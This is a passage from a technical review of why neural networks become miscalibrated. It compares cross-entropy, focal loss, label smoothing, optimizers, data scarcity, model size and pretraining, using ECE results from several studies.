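For $\gamma = 3$, this factor is about 1.29 at $p = 0.1$, 0.38 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.004 at $p = 0.9$. The network therefore learns faster than it would with cross-entropy from items it gets badly wrong, and almost stops learning from items it already classifies correctly with high confidence. In the experiments, the last-layer weights were at first larger with focal loss than with cross-entropy. They became smaller between epochs 150 and 250, around the time that the cross-entropy network was becoming miscalibrated.

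Focal loss slows the growth of the logits but does not stop it. Under plain gradient descent on the logit scale $s$, the scale eventually grows like $\ln t$ with cross-entropy, where $t$ is the number of steps, and like $\ln t / (\gamma + 1)$ with focal loss. When $\gamma$ is about 7 or higher, the gradient nearly vanishes while the network still assigns similar probabilities to the classes, and training fails.

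Focal loss is also not a proper loss, so the probability that minimizes it can differ from the true frequency. For the earlier group of inputs with 90% in the first class, focal loss is lowest at a probability of about 0.77 with $\gamma = 1$ and about 0.65 with $\gamma = 3$, rather than at 0.9. It can therefore improve calibration only when this bias towards low confidence offsets the overconfidence from overfitting the training set.

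### How the two losses compare

Mukhoti and colleagues compared cross-entropy, label smoothing with $\alpha = 0.05$, and focal loss on images and text. The table gives ECE in percent, followed in brackets by the temperature that minimized ECE on held-out data. A temperature above 1 suggests that the network was overconfident, and a temperature below 1 suggests that it was underconfident.

| Task and network | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal loss, $\gamma = 3$ |
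|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50-layer ResNet | 4.35 (2.5) | 2.96 (0.9) | 1.48 (1.1) |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 3.23 (2.2) | 4.26 (0.8) | 1.69 (0.9) |
| CIFAR-100, 50-layer ResNet | 17.52 (2.1) | 7.81 (1.1) | 5.13 (1.1) |
| Photographs in 200 classes, 50-layer ResNet | 15.32 (1.4) | 15.23 (0.7) | 1.87 (1.0) |
| News posts, convolutional network | 17.92 (3.4) | 4.79 (1.1) | 8.67 (1.5) |
| Film reviews, recurrent network | 7.37 (1.8) | 4.84 (1.2) | 16.05 (0.5) |

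Cross-entropy left every network overconfident. Label smoothing and focal loss usually helped, but each sometimes overcorrected. On the photographs in 200 classes, label smoothing hardly changed ECE, but the best temperature fell from 1.4 to 0.7, which suggests that it replaced overconfidence with about as much underconfidence. Focal loss also overcorrected on film reviews, where it more than doubled the ECE. Varying $\gamma$ with the probability of the true class reduced the ECE there to 9.19%, still worse than with cross-entropy. Accuracy mostly changed little, although focal loss raised the error rate on news posts from 26.7% to 29.3%.

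The results also depend on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Morosini and colleagues trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with several optimizers and losses. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes plain gradient steps on small batches, focal loss cut ECE from 8.1% to 2.9%. Label smoothing left ECE almost unchanged at 8.2%, though it raised accuracy from 75% to 81%. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) looks for weights at which small changes do not raise the loss much. With SAM, cross-entropy already had an ECE of only 2.0%, and label smoothing raised it to 6.7% and focal loss to 8.9%. There was little overconfidence left to correct, so both probably made the network underconfident. Desai and Durrett had already tried label smoothing on pretrained language networks in their work on fine-tuning.

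### Stopping early

Early stopping needs no new loss function. It ends training before the logits grow too large, but it also misses later improvements in accuracy. Mukhoti and colleagues measured how much accuracy their 50-layer ResNet lost this way on CIFAR-10.

| Loss and stopping point | Epoch | Test error | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, best held-out ECE | 151 | 7.34% | 1.69% |
| Cross-entropy, best held-out NLL | 153 | 6.69% | 2.28% |
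| Cross-entropy, full training | 350 | 4.95% | 4.35% |
| Focal loss with varying $\gamma$, full training | 350 | 4.98% | 1.55% |

Stopping at the best ECE made the network better calibrated but caused 239 more errors on the 10,000 test images. A network trained with focal loss and no early stopping did better on both measures. Berta and colleagues favour choosing the stopping point by ranking quality and recalibrating afterwards, but the comparison does not include this option.

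### Margins and the choice of optimizer

Morosini and colleagues connect calibration to margins with a formal bound. If $m$ is an item's margin and $K$ the number of classes, then

$$\mathrm{ECE} \leq (K - 1) \, \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-m}\bigr]$$

The proof starts from the fact that ECE cannot exceed the average distance between an item's confidence and its correctness (1 or 0), because averaging within bins can cancel differences but not increase them. For each item, that distance is at most 1 minus the probability of the true class, which under softmax is at most $(K-1)e^{-m}$.

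The bound is informative on the training set but not on test data. In the two-class example at $s = 5$, every training item has a margin of 5, so the bound is 0.0067, practically the same as the true training ECE. On the test set, a tenth of the items have a margin of −5, and the bound is about 14.8, while the true ECE is 0.093. Since no ECE can exceed 1, a few confident mistakes are enough to make the bound useless. The paper also derives a lower bound for networks that make no training errors, so their training ECE must fall as the margins grow.

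The same average of $e^{-m}$ also limits sharpness, a measure of how strongly the loss curves when the weights change, provided that the logits are not too sensitive to the weights. One might therefore expect sharpness and ECE to rise and fall together. To test this, Morosini and colleagues trained a small network with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10 and calculated the correlation between the two over the course of training. These are averages over four learning rates:

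| Optimizer | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| SGD | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| SAM | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| AdamW | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Muon | 0.63 | −0.10 |

The correlation disappeared on test data with AdamW, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight, and with Muon, which makes the step about equally large in every direction. Morosini and colleagues attribute this to margins. Muon produced unusually large margins on the training set, which brought training ECE close to zero, but the network also became more confident about test images it misclassified.

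The two-class example shows that a flatter loss need not mean better calibration on new data. The curvature of cross-entropy with respect to the margin is $p(1-p)$, whether the answer is right or wrong. As $s$ goes from 2.2 to 5, this curvature falls from 0.09 to 0.007, while test ECE rises from 0 to 0.093. The curvature is only part of sharpness, which also depends on how the logits respond to the weights.

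How optimizers size their steps may explain why SGD behaved differently. Plain gradient descent takes smaller steps as the training loss flattens out, which is why the scale $s$ needs about 22,000 steps to grow from 5 to 10. An optimizer that always moved $s$ by 0.02 would need only 250. AdamW and Muon rescale their steps, so they may reach very large margins much sooner. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* likewise predicts that the outward push on the last layer persists when the optimizer normalizes its steps. If this explanation is right, the correlation for SGD might also break down with enough further training, but that is conjecture.

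The correlation's failure does not mean that AdamW and Muon generally produce worse calibration. In the 20-layer ResNet, cross-entropy training gave test ECEs of 8.1% with SGD, 6.1% with AdamW and 6.5% with Muon, each about a third of the corresponding error rate. With SAM, the ECE was about 13% of the error rate.

Morosini and colleagues also propose a training objective meant to make margins more reliable rather than smaller. It adds one penalty when predictions change under small, deliberately harmful changes to the image, and another when the margin is very sensitive to the input. With Muon, the objective cut test ECE from 6.5% to 1.9% and raised accuracy from 80.3% to 81.7%. With SAM, ECE fell only from 2.0% to 1.7%, well within the variation between runs. Each training step also takes more computation because the method has to search for the harmful changes, and they tested it only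 on small images.

Their results suggest that large training margins do no harm if they carry over to new inputs. With ordinary cross-entropy, the margins did not carry over well. Under all four optimizers, the ResNet classified at least 99.5% of its training images correctly and had a training ECE of 0.6% or less, but its test ECE ranged from 2.0% to 8.1%.

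## The case that scarce data, not size, is the cause

When large training margins do not carry over to new inputs, the network has learned patterns that hold only for its training examples. More examples should then reduce overconfidence, whatever the network's size. Guo and colleagues could not test this because they used the same training set for every network in their depth and width experiments. One test is to look for overconfidence in a model too small to memorize its training examples.

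### Overconfidence in a small and correct model

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, studied logistic regression, which is equivalent to a single-layer network. It passes a weighted sum of $d$ input features through the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, the two-class form of softmax. In their setup, the labels follow a logistic model with true weights $w_\star$, so the model can represent the true label probabilities exactly. The number of training examples $n$ is much larger than $d$, so the model has too few weights to memorize the training set.

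They proved that the fitted model $\hat f$ is overconfident anyway, at every confidence level $p$ between 0.5 and 1. If $n$ and $d$ both grow large while their ratio stays fixed, then for small $d/n$

$$p - \mathbb{P}\bigl(Y = 1 \mid \hat f(x) = p\bigr) \approx C_p \, \frac{d}{n}, \qquad C_p > 0$$

Doubling the data halves the overconfidence but never reverses it.

The proof starts from an exact expression for the left-hand side. If $\hat w$ is the fitted weight vector, $\theta$ the angle between it and the true one, and $Z$ a standard normal variable, the overconfidence at $p$ is

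$$\Delta_p = p - \mathbb{E}_Z\left[\sigma\left(\frac{\lVert w_\star \rVert}{\lVert \hat w \rVert} \cos\theta \; \sigma^{-1}(p) + \lVert w_\star \rVert \sin\theta \; Z\right)\right]$$

Here $\sigma^{-1}(p)$ is the logit that produces a confidence of $p$. If the fitted weights equal the true ones, the bracket contains only this logit, so $\Delta_p$ is zero. Two kinds of error make $\Delta_p$ positive.

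The fitted weights can be too long, in which case the fraction in front is less than 1 and the true logit is smaller than the fitted one. Cross-entropy produces the same excess of scale in a deep network, but here the excess is limited because the model gets some training examples wrong.

The fitted weights can also point in the wrong direction. The fitted logit then depends partly on noise, so when it is high, the true logit is usually lower, and the cosine measures how much lower. The sine term spreads the true logits around their average, which lowers the average probability a little more because the logistic function flattens out above zero.

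The two errors are related because fitting adds a random sideways component to the weights, which both turns the vector and lengthens it. Fitting also stretches the weights slightly along the true direction. For true weights of length 1 and a hundred examples per weight, the formulas of Bai and colleagues give fitted weights that are about 3.4% too long and about 12 degrees off. Only about 88.7% of the answers given with 0.9 confidence would be right. The extra length causes about half of this shortfall, and the error in direction causes the rest. With 20 examples per weight, the shortfall is roughly five times as large.

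### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes normally distributed inputs, labels from a true logistic model, training without a weight penalty, and a $d$ that grows along with $n$. If $d$ stays fixed while $n$ grows, classical statistics predicts a calibration error that is about equally likely to be positive or negative.

Simulations with 100 weights and between 4 and 100 examples per weight matched the theory closely, so the theory doesn't require enormous numbers of weights or examples. Bai and colleagues also fitted a five-class version to 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, first with the true labels and then with artificial labels drawn from the fitted model itself, which ensured that the model had the right form. It was overconfident in both cases, and more so with the artificial labels, so a mismatch between model and data cannot be the whole explanation. However, the experiment did not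 test the model with ample data. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the five-class model had 15,360 weights and fewer than two images per weight.

Overconfidence isn't inevitable, even in theory. Bai and colleagues extended the analysis to other S-shaped functions, each trained with its matching loss. Wherever such a curve bends downwards above zero, as the logistic function always does, the fitted model is overconfident. They then constructed a curve that bends upwards just above zero:

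$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{z - \sin z}{4\pi} \qquad \text{for } |z| \leq 2\pi$$

In simulations, this model was underconfident only at confidence levels between 0.50 and 0.51. Every curve that levels off at 1 must bend downwards somewhere, so no such curve can make the model underconfident at all levels.

In the theorem, overconfidence depends on the ratio $d/n$, so doubling the number of weights increases it as much as halving the number of examples. The theorem therefore doesn't really support blaming scarce data rather than size. But it does show that a model can become overconfident even when it is too small to memorize its training set.

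### Scarce data and a single best fit

Scarce data alone does not make a classifier overconfident. In *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) compared logistic regression with the ideal Bayesian classifier, which averages the predictions of all possible weight vectors, giving more influence to those that the data make more plausible. The Bayesian classifier is calibrated at every confidence level with any amount of data, since its probabilities stay close to 0.5 when it has learned little. With ten examples per weight, its error was 17.3% and that of logistic regression was 17.4%, but only logistic regression was overconfident.

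The overconfidence therefore comes from choosing a single best-fitting set of weights when many others are also plausible given the data. Averaging predictions over all the plausible sets is impractical for a large network and requires knowing how the labels are generated.

A weight penalty is an easier remedy. As Clarté and colleagues made the penalty stronger, logistic regression went from overconfident to underconfident. In most settings, the penalty with the lowest validation loss left much less overconfidence than the one with the lowest validation error. This resembles the conflict between accuracy and calibration that Guo and colleagues found in a ResNet.

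Their results also cover very scarce and very plentiful data. In one noisy setting, a straight boundary can separate the training classes perfectly when there are fewer than about 2.4 examples per weight, and without a penalty the weights then grow without limit. With plentiful data, the overconfidence levelled off at about 0.001 instead of vanishing, because the labels followed a slightly different curve from the logistic one. An error that small doesn't matter in practice, but a real network may be much further from the true form.

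### The same network with reused and fresh images

There is no comparable theorem for deep networks, so the evidence has to come from experiments. In *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues split the ECE on test data into two parts:

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{test}} \leq \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{train}} + \bigl|\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{test}} - \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{train}}\bigr|$$

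The last term is the calibration generalization gap, named after the ordinary generalization gap between test error and training error.

In experiments by Carrell and colleagues, training ECE stayed close to zero throughout training, even when the network still made many training errors. This is probably because, as in the two-class example of logit scale, training keeps adjusting the scale until confidence and accuracy agree on the training set. Test ECE therefore consisted almost entirely of the calibration gap, which never exceeded the ordinary gap. Carrell and colleagues present both results as regularities with likely exceptions, not as theorems.

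They needed far more images than CIFAR-10 contains to change the gap without changing the network, so they used CIFAR-5m, a collection of about five million artificial images that imitate CIFAR-10. They trained two copies of a small vision transformer on these images to tell cars from trucks. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another with the attention mechanism used in language models. One copy trained on the same 10,000 images in each of 100 epochs. The other trained on 10,000 new images in each epoch, a million in total. The copies had the same size and number of updates, and differed only in how many distinct images they were trained on.

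The copy trained on reused images and the copy trained on fresh images had similar test ECEs for about the first 500 updates. The ECE of the copy with reused images then climbed, while that of the copy with fresh images fell to nearly zero. In the first thousand updates, the copy with reused images sometimes had a test error above 20% but an ECE below 5%. After about 4,000 updates, it made almost no training errors, most of its confidences were in the highest bin, and its test ECE was close to its test error.

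Carrell and colleagues also trained networks on fixed sets of 500 to 10,000 images, and the final ECE rose roughly in line with test error. When they used fresh images instead, ECE stayed at or below about 5% over a wide range of test errors.

This is the best evidence that data matters independently of size, because the network stayed the same. However, the contrast is probably larger than it would be in ordinary practice, because the experiments used no data augmentation and little or no weight decay. Both techniques would have limited overfitting in the network trained on reused images.

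### Why test ECE approaches test error

Suppose a network classifies every training image correctly but gets 10% of test images wrong. With enough cross-entropy training, its confidence approaches 1 on nearly every input, including those it gets wrong. All of its test predictions then fall in the top bin, where confidence is 1 and accuracy is 0.9, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.1, the same as the test error. On the training set, confidence and accuracy are both 1, so the ECE is zero. The gap between training and test ECE is therefore as large as the gap between training and test error.

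In practice, training stops before this point but can get close. When Mukhoti and colleagues trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, its ECE reached 88% of its test error.

The example also shows that the bound is less informative than it looks. Once a network makes no training errors, the ordinary gap equals its test error. If the network is also overconfident throughout, its ECE cannot exceed its test error anyway.

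The bound is also only an upper limit, so a large gap does not ensure bad calibration, although a small gap ensures good calibration if training ECE is near zero. In Morosini and colleagues' 20-layer ResNets, the gap was roughly 20 points with Muon and 15 with SAM, but ECE was more than three times as high with Muon. So the training method affects how much of the gap turns into overconfidence.

More data doesn't always reduce overconfidence at practical scales. *Strong Lensing Cosmology with Population-level Calibrated Neural Ratio Estimation* (2026) trained a classifier on about 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 million images of gravitational lenses. The classifier's estimates of cosmological quantities were overconfident, and four times as much data brought no detectable improvement. If overconfidence were proportional to $d/n$, it should have fallen by three quarters. The study could not rule out that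 ten times as much data or more would help. The comparison is also loose because the overconfidence was in estimates of physical quantities, not class probabilities.

### Large image models with good calibration

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues compared 180 image models from 16 families, nearly all of them trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, which process images as patches without convolutional layers, were among the most accurate and best calibrated. The largest of these networks have around 600 million weights, and they should be among the most overconfident if size itself were the cause.

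Moving from a smaller vision transformer to a larger one cut the error from 19.4% to 11.8% and raised ECE only from 1.0% to 1.7%. Guo and colleagues' 152-layer ResNet is far smaller than the largest transformers, yet its ECE on ImageNet was more than three times that of the larger vision transformer.

Size still had some effect. ECE was about 5% of the error rate for the smaller transformer and 14% for the larger one, and in most families the larger models had higher ECEs. But at any given accuracy, vision transformers were better calibrated than BiT, a family of large pretrained ResNets, and changing the size of a BiT model could not close that gap.

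The amount of pretraining data did not explain it either. A BiT model with about 25 million weights had ECEs of 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85% after pretraining on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. One with about 388 million weights had ECEs of 2.72%, 3.11% and 2.36%. All these ECEs were measured after temperature scaling, which removes any general excess of confidence. Minderer and colleagues concluded that architecture was probably a major cause. They speculated that built-in assumptions about how nearby parts of an image relate, which convolutional networks have, made a difference.

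These results are evidence against size as the cause, but they are weaker evidence about scarce data, because Minderer and colleagues varied the pretraining images and kept the same 1.3 million labelled images for fine-tuning. The largest vision transformer has nearly 500 weights per labelled image, so its data would be extremely scarce if every weight counted as it does in logistic regression. The number of weights therefore can't be the right $d$ for a pretrained network.

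How ECE is measured also matters when the differences are this small. The more accurate BiT models appeared better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins.

### Doubts about architecture

Later comparisons have weakened the case that architecture is the cause. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) found that ConvNeXt, a modernized convolutional network, was better calibrated than a vision transformer when both learned from labelled images. Minderer and colleagues had found the opposite for older convolutional networks.

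*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that ConvNeXt and two newer transformers, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4%, compared with 81.8% and 3.8% for an older vision transformer. After fine-tuning on four collections of 780 to about 109,000 medical images, the convolutional networks were consistently better calibrated than the transformers, so the ranking of architectures depends on the data.

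Hekler and colleagues did not separate the effects of design, pretraining and regularization. The training recipe is a plausible cause of the underconfidence, because in the earlier comparison by Minderer and colleagues, the one strongly underconfident model family was also the only one trained with label smoothing. Whatever the cause, underconfidence in large, accurate networks is hard to explain if size drives confidence up.

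### Separating size from the generalization gap

Two experiments would settle most of the dispute, one that varies the generalization gap at a fixed network size and one that varies the size at a fixed gap.

Carrell and colleagues came close to running the ideal experiment at a fixed model size. Khan and Misri got a similar result with a pretrained text encoder, in runs that used about the same number of updates.

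| Training rows | Epochs | Updates | Error | ECE | ECE / error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 143 | 54 | 162 | 23.8% | 20.6% | 0.87 |
| 564 | 20 | 160 | 19.4% | 13.1% | 0.68 |
| 2,818 | 4 | 160 | 13.1% | 7.0% | 0.53 |

ECE fell by two thirds as the data grew about twentyfold, with the same network and number of updates. The first two rows are single runs, but the differences are large.

With four epochs at every size, however, ECE showed no clear trend. It was highest with 281 rows, at 9.6%, and lowest with 564, at 4.1%. Four epochs on 143 rows amount to only 12 updates, probably too few to fit the rows closely. Scarce data seems to hurt calibration mostly when training continues long enough to fit it, so this explanation depends partly on the cross-entropy one.

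Changing the size while keeping the gap fixed is harder, because a larger network usually generalizes differently. Perhaps the closest result is in *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs* (2023), which compares two sizes of XLM-R, a language network pretrained on many languages. On one test, the larger size gave exactly the right answer 56.0% of the time and the smaller 54.9%, but ECE was 21.6% for the larger and 12.4% for the smaller. If their training errors were also similar, the gap hardly changed and size caused the higher ECE. On a second test, ECE rose from 14.8% to 20.3% with size, although accuracy rose by about seven points. The paper concludes that calibration improves with size, but on these two tests the larger network was worse calibrated.

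Larger networks can be better calibrated on out-of-domain data. *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (2023) found that the out-of-domain ECE of fine-tuned image models fell almost linearly with the logarithm of their size, and also fell with more pretraining data. The larger models generalized better too, so their generalization gaps presumably shrank along with their ECEs. This fits the explanation that overconfidence comes from the gap and contradicts the explanation that it comes from size alone.

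A cleaner test would be to train several sizes of one network on reused CIFAR-5m images and stop each at the same generalization gap. If their ECEs were the same, size would affect ECE only through the gap. Higher ECEs in the larger networks would mean that size has an effect of its own.

The accounts lead to different predictions for a large pretrained network fine-tuned on a few thousand labels. Khan and Misri's encoder, for example, has about 140,000 weights per training row. If size is the main cause of overconfidence, such a network should be badly overconfident, and a larger version should be worse. If cross-entropy is the main cause, the number of epochs should matter most; three or four might do little harm, but fifty should do a lot. It is less clear what to expect if architecture is the main cause, because the results for vision transformers on ImageNet and on medical images conflict.

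If the generalization gap causes overconfidence, the degree of overconfidence should depend on how well the network handles new inputs. A network that classifies 95% of them correctly should have an ECE of no more than about 5%, however many weights it has. Pretraining should help to the extent that it lets the network generalize better from a few thousand labels, and a larger pretrained network need not be more overconfident. Overconfidence should be worst on hard tasks and on out-of-domain data, where the gap is widest.

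## The case that fine-tuned pretrained transformers are well calibrated

Guo and colleagues' results suggested that language models with a hundred million parameters or more would be badly overconfident. In 2020, Desai and Durrett fine-tuned two such models and found that they were not badly overconfident on data similar to their training data. Their paper is the main source of the claim that fine-tuned transformers are well calibrated.

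### Four models on three pairs of datasets

Two of the four models, Decomposable Attention (DA) and ESIM, are small, with 382,000 and about 4 million parameters respectively. Both start from pretrained word vectors but learn everything else from the task's labeled examples. The other two, BERT and RoBERTa, are transformers with about 110 million parameters each, first trained to fill in words removed from general text. RoBERTa had more of this pretraining, on a larger corpus.

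Each task paired a dataset for fine-tuning with an out-of-domain one for testing. The first task was to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It paired SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, with MNLI, whose sentences come from many genres. The second was to classify whether two texts mean the same thing, and it paired Quora Question Pairs (QQP) with TwitterPPDB, which consists of tweets. The third was to pick the most plausible of four continuations, and it paired SWAG with HellaSWAG, whose options were chosen to be hard for pretrained models. All numbers are averages over five runs.

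| Fine-tuned on | Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE / error | Out-of-domain accuracy | Out-of-domain ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | DA | 84.6% | 1.02% | 0.07 | 57.1% | 8.79% |
| | ESIM | 88.3% | 1.33% | 0.11 | 60.9% | 12.78% |
| | BERT | 90.0% | 2.54% | 0.26 | 73.5% | 7.03% |
| | RoBERTa | 91.2% | 1.93% | 0.22 | 78.8% | 3.62% |
| QQP | DA | 85.9% | 3.37% | 0.24 | 83.4% | 9.79% |
| | ESIM | 87.8% | 3.65% | 0.30 | 84.0% | 8.38% |
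| | BERT | 90.3% | 2.71% | 0.28 | 87.6% | 8.51% |
| | RoBERTa | 91.1% | 2.33% | 0.26 | 86.7% | 9.55% |
| SWAG | DA | 46.8% | 5.98% | 0.11 | 32.5% | 40.37% |
| | ESIM | 52.1% | 7.01% | 0.15 | 32.1% | 19.57% |
| | BERT | 79.4% | 2.49% | 0.12 | 34.5% | 12.62% |
| | RoBERTa | 82.5% | 1.76% | 0.10 | 41.7% | 11.93% |

In-domain, the transformers' ECEs ranged from 1.76% to 2.71%, while the older models' ranged from 1.02% to 7.01%. The transformers' ECEs were low even though BERT has nearly 300 times as many parameters as DA, so size alone does not determine calibration. On SNLI, however, DA, the simplest model, was better calibrated than both transformers. Of the two older models, the larger was more accurate but had a higher ECE on all three tasks, the same pattern Guo and colleagues found in image networks.

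The transformers had lower ECEs on QQP and SWAG largely because they made fewer mistakes. Relative to error rate, their ECEs were close to those of the older models on these two datasets and higher on SNLI. Still, the transformers' ECEs were only 10% to 28% of their error rates, far below the 59% for Guo and colleagues' ResNet on CIFAR-100.

Out-of-domain, the transformers' ECEs rose to between 3.62% and 12.62%. Pretraining reduced calibration error substantially on two of the three datasets. RoBERTa's ECE was 3.5 times lower than ESIM's on MNLI and 3.4 times lower than DA's on HellaSWAG. Pretraining brought no clear benefit on the tweets, where ESIM had the lowest ECE of the four models. BERT became less confident on HellaSWAG, where its average confidence must have been about 47%, compared with roughly 80% on SWAG. However, its accuracy on HellaSWAG was only 34.5%, and guessing would have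 given 25%.

The HellaSWAG figures also depend heavily on which examples are tested. Desai and Durrett split the available data into two halves of about 5,000 examples and tested on one. On the other half, BERT's ECE was 2.24% and RoBERTa's was 5.71%, and RoBERTa's accuracy was 59.0%. Chance cannot explain a 17-point difference in accuracy between halves of that size, so the halves must have differed in content.

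### Learned temperatures and label smoothing

Desai and Durrett's in-domain temperatures were fairly close to 1, ranging from 0.99 to 1.39, whereas the networks that Mukhoti and colleagues trained with cross-entropy needed 1.4 to 3.4. Temperature scaling reduced the transformers' in-domain ECEs to between 0.76% and 1.14%. The same temperatures improved out-of-domain calibration much less, and BERT's ECE on HellaSWAG stayed at about 12.8%. Temperatures fitted to the out-of-domain datasets were 1.25 and 1.41 for MNLI but between 2.77 and 3.61 for the other two datasets.

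BERT's temperature for SWAG was 0.99, which barely changes any probability, yet temperature scaling supposedly cut its ECE there from 2.49% to 0.85%. Perhaps the published temperatures come from single runs and the ECEs from all five.

Label smoothing made in-domain calibration worse on every task. Desai and Durrett set $\alpha$ to 0.1, so with three classes the targets are 0.9 for the true class and 0.05 for each of the others. If the predicted class is right with probability $q$, the smoothed loss is lowest at a confidence of

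$$0.9q + 0.05(1 - q) = 0.05 + 0.85q$$

At RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI, a model that matched the smoothed targets perfectly would have an average confidence of about 0.82, almost nine points below its accuracy. With label smoothing, RoBERTa's expected calibration error (ECE) on SNLI rose from 1.93% to 6.38%.

On HellaSWAG, the same reduction in confidence helped because the models were overconfident there. RoBERTa's ECE fell from 11.93% to 2.14% and BERT's from 12.62% to 5.73%. Lowering confidence on all inputs is enough to produce these improvements, even if the smoothed models are no better at recognizing unfamiliar inputs. On MNLI, where RoBERTa was only mildly overconfident, smoothing raised its ECE from 3.62% to 4.50%.

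### Why pretraining might help

A network without pretraining has to learn both the language and the task from labeled examples. A pretrained network already has features (internal signals that respond to properties of the text) that capture much of what the task needs. Fine-tuning may have to change these features only slightly, and they are likely to work on new inputs because they were learned from a large and varied corpus. The generalization gap then stays small.

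Fine-tuning is also short. Desai and Durrett trained for at most three epochs, with small learning rates, and stopped early if results on held-out data got worse. Mukhoti and colleagues trained their ResNet for 350 epochs, which gave its logits far more time to grow.

However, these experiments cannot separate the effect of pretraining from the effect of having plenty of data. SNLI has 549,368 training examples, QQP 363,871 and SWAG 73,547. BERT therefore had about 200 parameters per example on SNLI, while Khan and Misri's encoder had about 140,000. Training for three passes over half a million examples is closer to Carrell and colleagues' training on fresh images than to their training on reused ones. Plentiful data would also explain why DA and ESIM were so well calibrated on SNLI without pretraining. The transformers had their largest in-domain advantage on SWAG, which has the fewest examples,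 but SWAG was also by far the hardest task for the older models.

The comparison between BERT and RoBERTa has a similar problem. RoBERTa had the lower in-domain ECE on all three tasks, and Desai and Durrett credited its better pretraining. But they also fine-tuned RoBERTa with half the learning rate, twice the batch size, and a weight decay of 0.1, while BERT had no weight decay.

### When no simple adjustment can lower the loss

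Błasiok and colleagues give a more general reason to expect calibration. A proper loss is lowest on average when the predicted probability matches the true frequency. If a two-class model gives 0.95 to inputs of which only 90% belong to the class, it could therefore lower its loss by replacing 0.95 with 0.90. More generally, a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such remapping of its probabilities lowers its expected loss on new inputs.

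A network cannot easily carry out every possible remapping, so the main theorem allows only gentle ones. A gentle remapping changes a probability $v$ to $v + \eta(v)$, where $\eta$ never changes faster than $v$ does. The post-processing gap, $\mathrm{pGap}$, is the most that such a remapping could reduce the squared loss. The theorem relates it to the smooth calibration error, a relative of ECE that needs no bins:

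$$\mathrm{smCE}(f) = \sup_{\eta} \, \mathbb{E}\bigl[(y - f(x)) \, \eta(f(x))\bigr], \qquad \mathrm{smCE}(f)^2 \leq \mathrm{pGap}(f)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the predicted probability, $y$ is 1 or 0, and $\eta$ ranges over functions between −1 and 1 with the same limit on how fast they can change. If the model gives 0.95 to every input and the true frequency is 0.90, the smooth calibration error is 0.05. The best remapping lowers the expected squared error by $0.05^2 = 0.0025$, so the bound holds with equality. If no gentle remapping can lower the expected squared error by more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. Błasiok and colleagues prove a similar result for cross-entropy, with remappings of the logits.

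The argument that training will reach this state is separate from the theorem and partly informal. A few extra layers could carry out a gentle remapping, so training a deep network would probably already have made such an easy improvement. Błasiok and colleagues prove a version of this for training that minimizes the loss plus a complexity penalty, provided that the remapping adds little to the penalty. For ordinary gradient descent, it remains a plausible assumption. Logistic regression has no extra layers to use, which is why their earlier counterexample could stay miscalibrated.

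### The extension to language models

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, apply the argument to models that write out their answers. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning, so they group all possible answers by meaning and take the probability of the most likely group as the model's confidence. They prove that this confidence is perfectly calibrated exactly when the model's loss cannot be reduced by shifting the probability of every string in that group by an amount that depends only on the confidence.

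Two further steps are conjectures with partial proofs. The first is that pretraining leaves no improvement that is easy to learn. The second is that these adjustments are easy to learn whenever the model's distribution over meanings can be predicted from the question alone.

Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. They ran more than 650 evaluations on four sets of open-ended questions, sampling 50 answers to each question from models of about 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the models with only pretraining were well calibrated when they answered directly, and their calibration did not depend noticeably on size. When these models reasoned at length about mathematics before answering, they became underconfident. This is consistent with the theory, because the final answer is then hard to predict from the question.

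Many models further trained to follow instructions were overconfident, but the kind of training mattered. In one family built on a seven-billion-parameter model, the version fine-tuned only with cross-entropy stayed better calibrated than one that had also learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Fine-tuning with a proper loss such as cross-entropy therefore need not destroy calibration. However, the cross-entropy version learned to follow instructions in general, which is quite different from learning one classification task from a few thousand labels.

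### Where fine-tuning breaks the condition

The theorems are about the loss on new inputs. In pretraining, this is nearly the same as the training loss because the model sees most of its text only once, but the two can be very different when fine-tuning repeats a small dataset.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa, a successor to BERT and RoBERTa, on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. In five runs, it answered every training question correctly, with a training loss below 0.001. On held-out questions, its accuracy was 81% to 82%, but its loss was 1.10 to 1.18. Even the crude adjustment of giving every answer a confidence of 0.82 would cut that loss to about 0.47. On MRPC, a paraphrase recognition task, accuracy was about 89% and the loss was 0.52 to 0.58, while a constant confidence of 0.89 would have given a loss of about 0.35.

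Temperature scaling is also a simple adjustment, so Desai and Durrett's temperatures roughly indicate how close their transformers came to meeting the condition. The temperatures of 1.34 and 1.39 on QQP suggest that the transformers fell slightly short.

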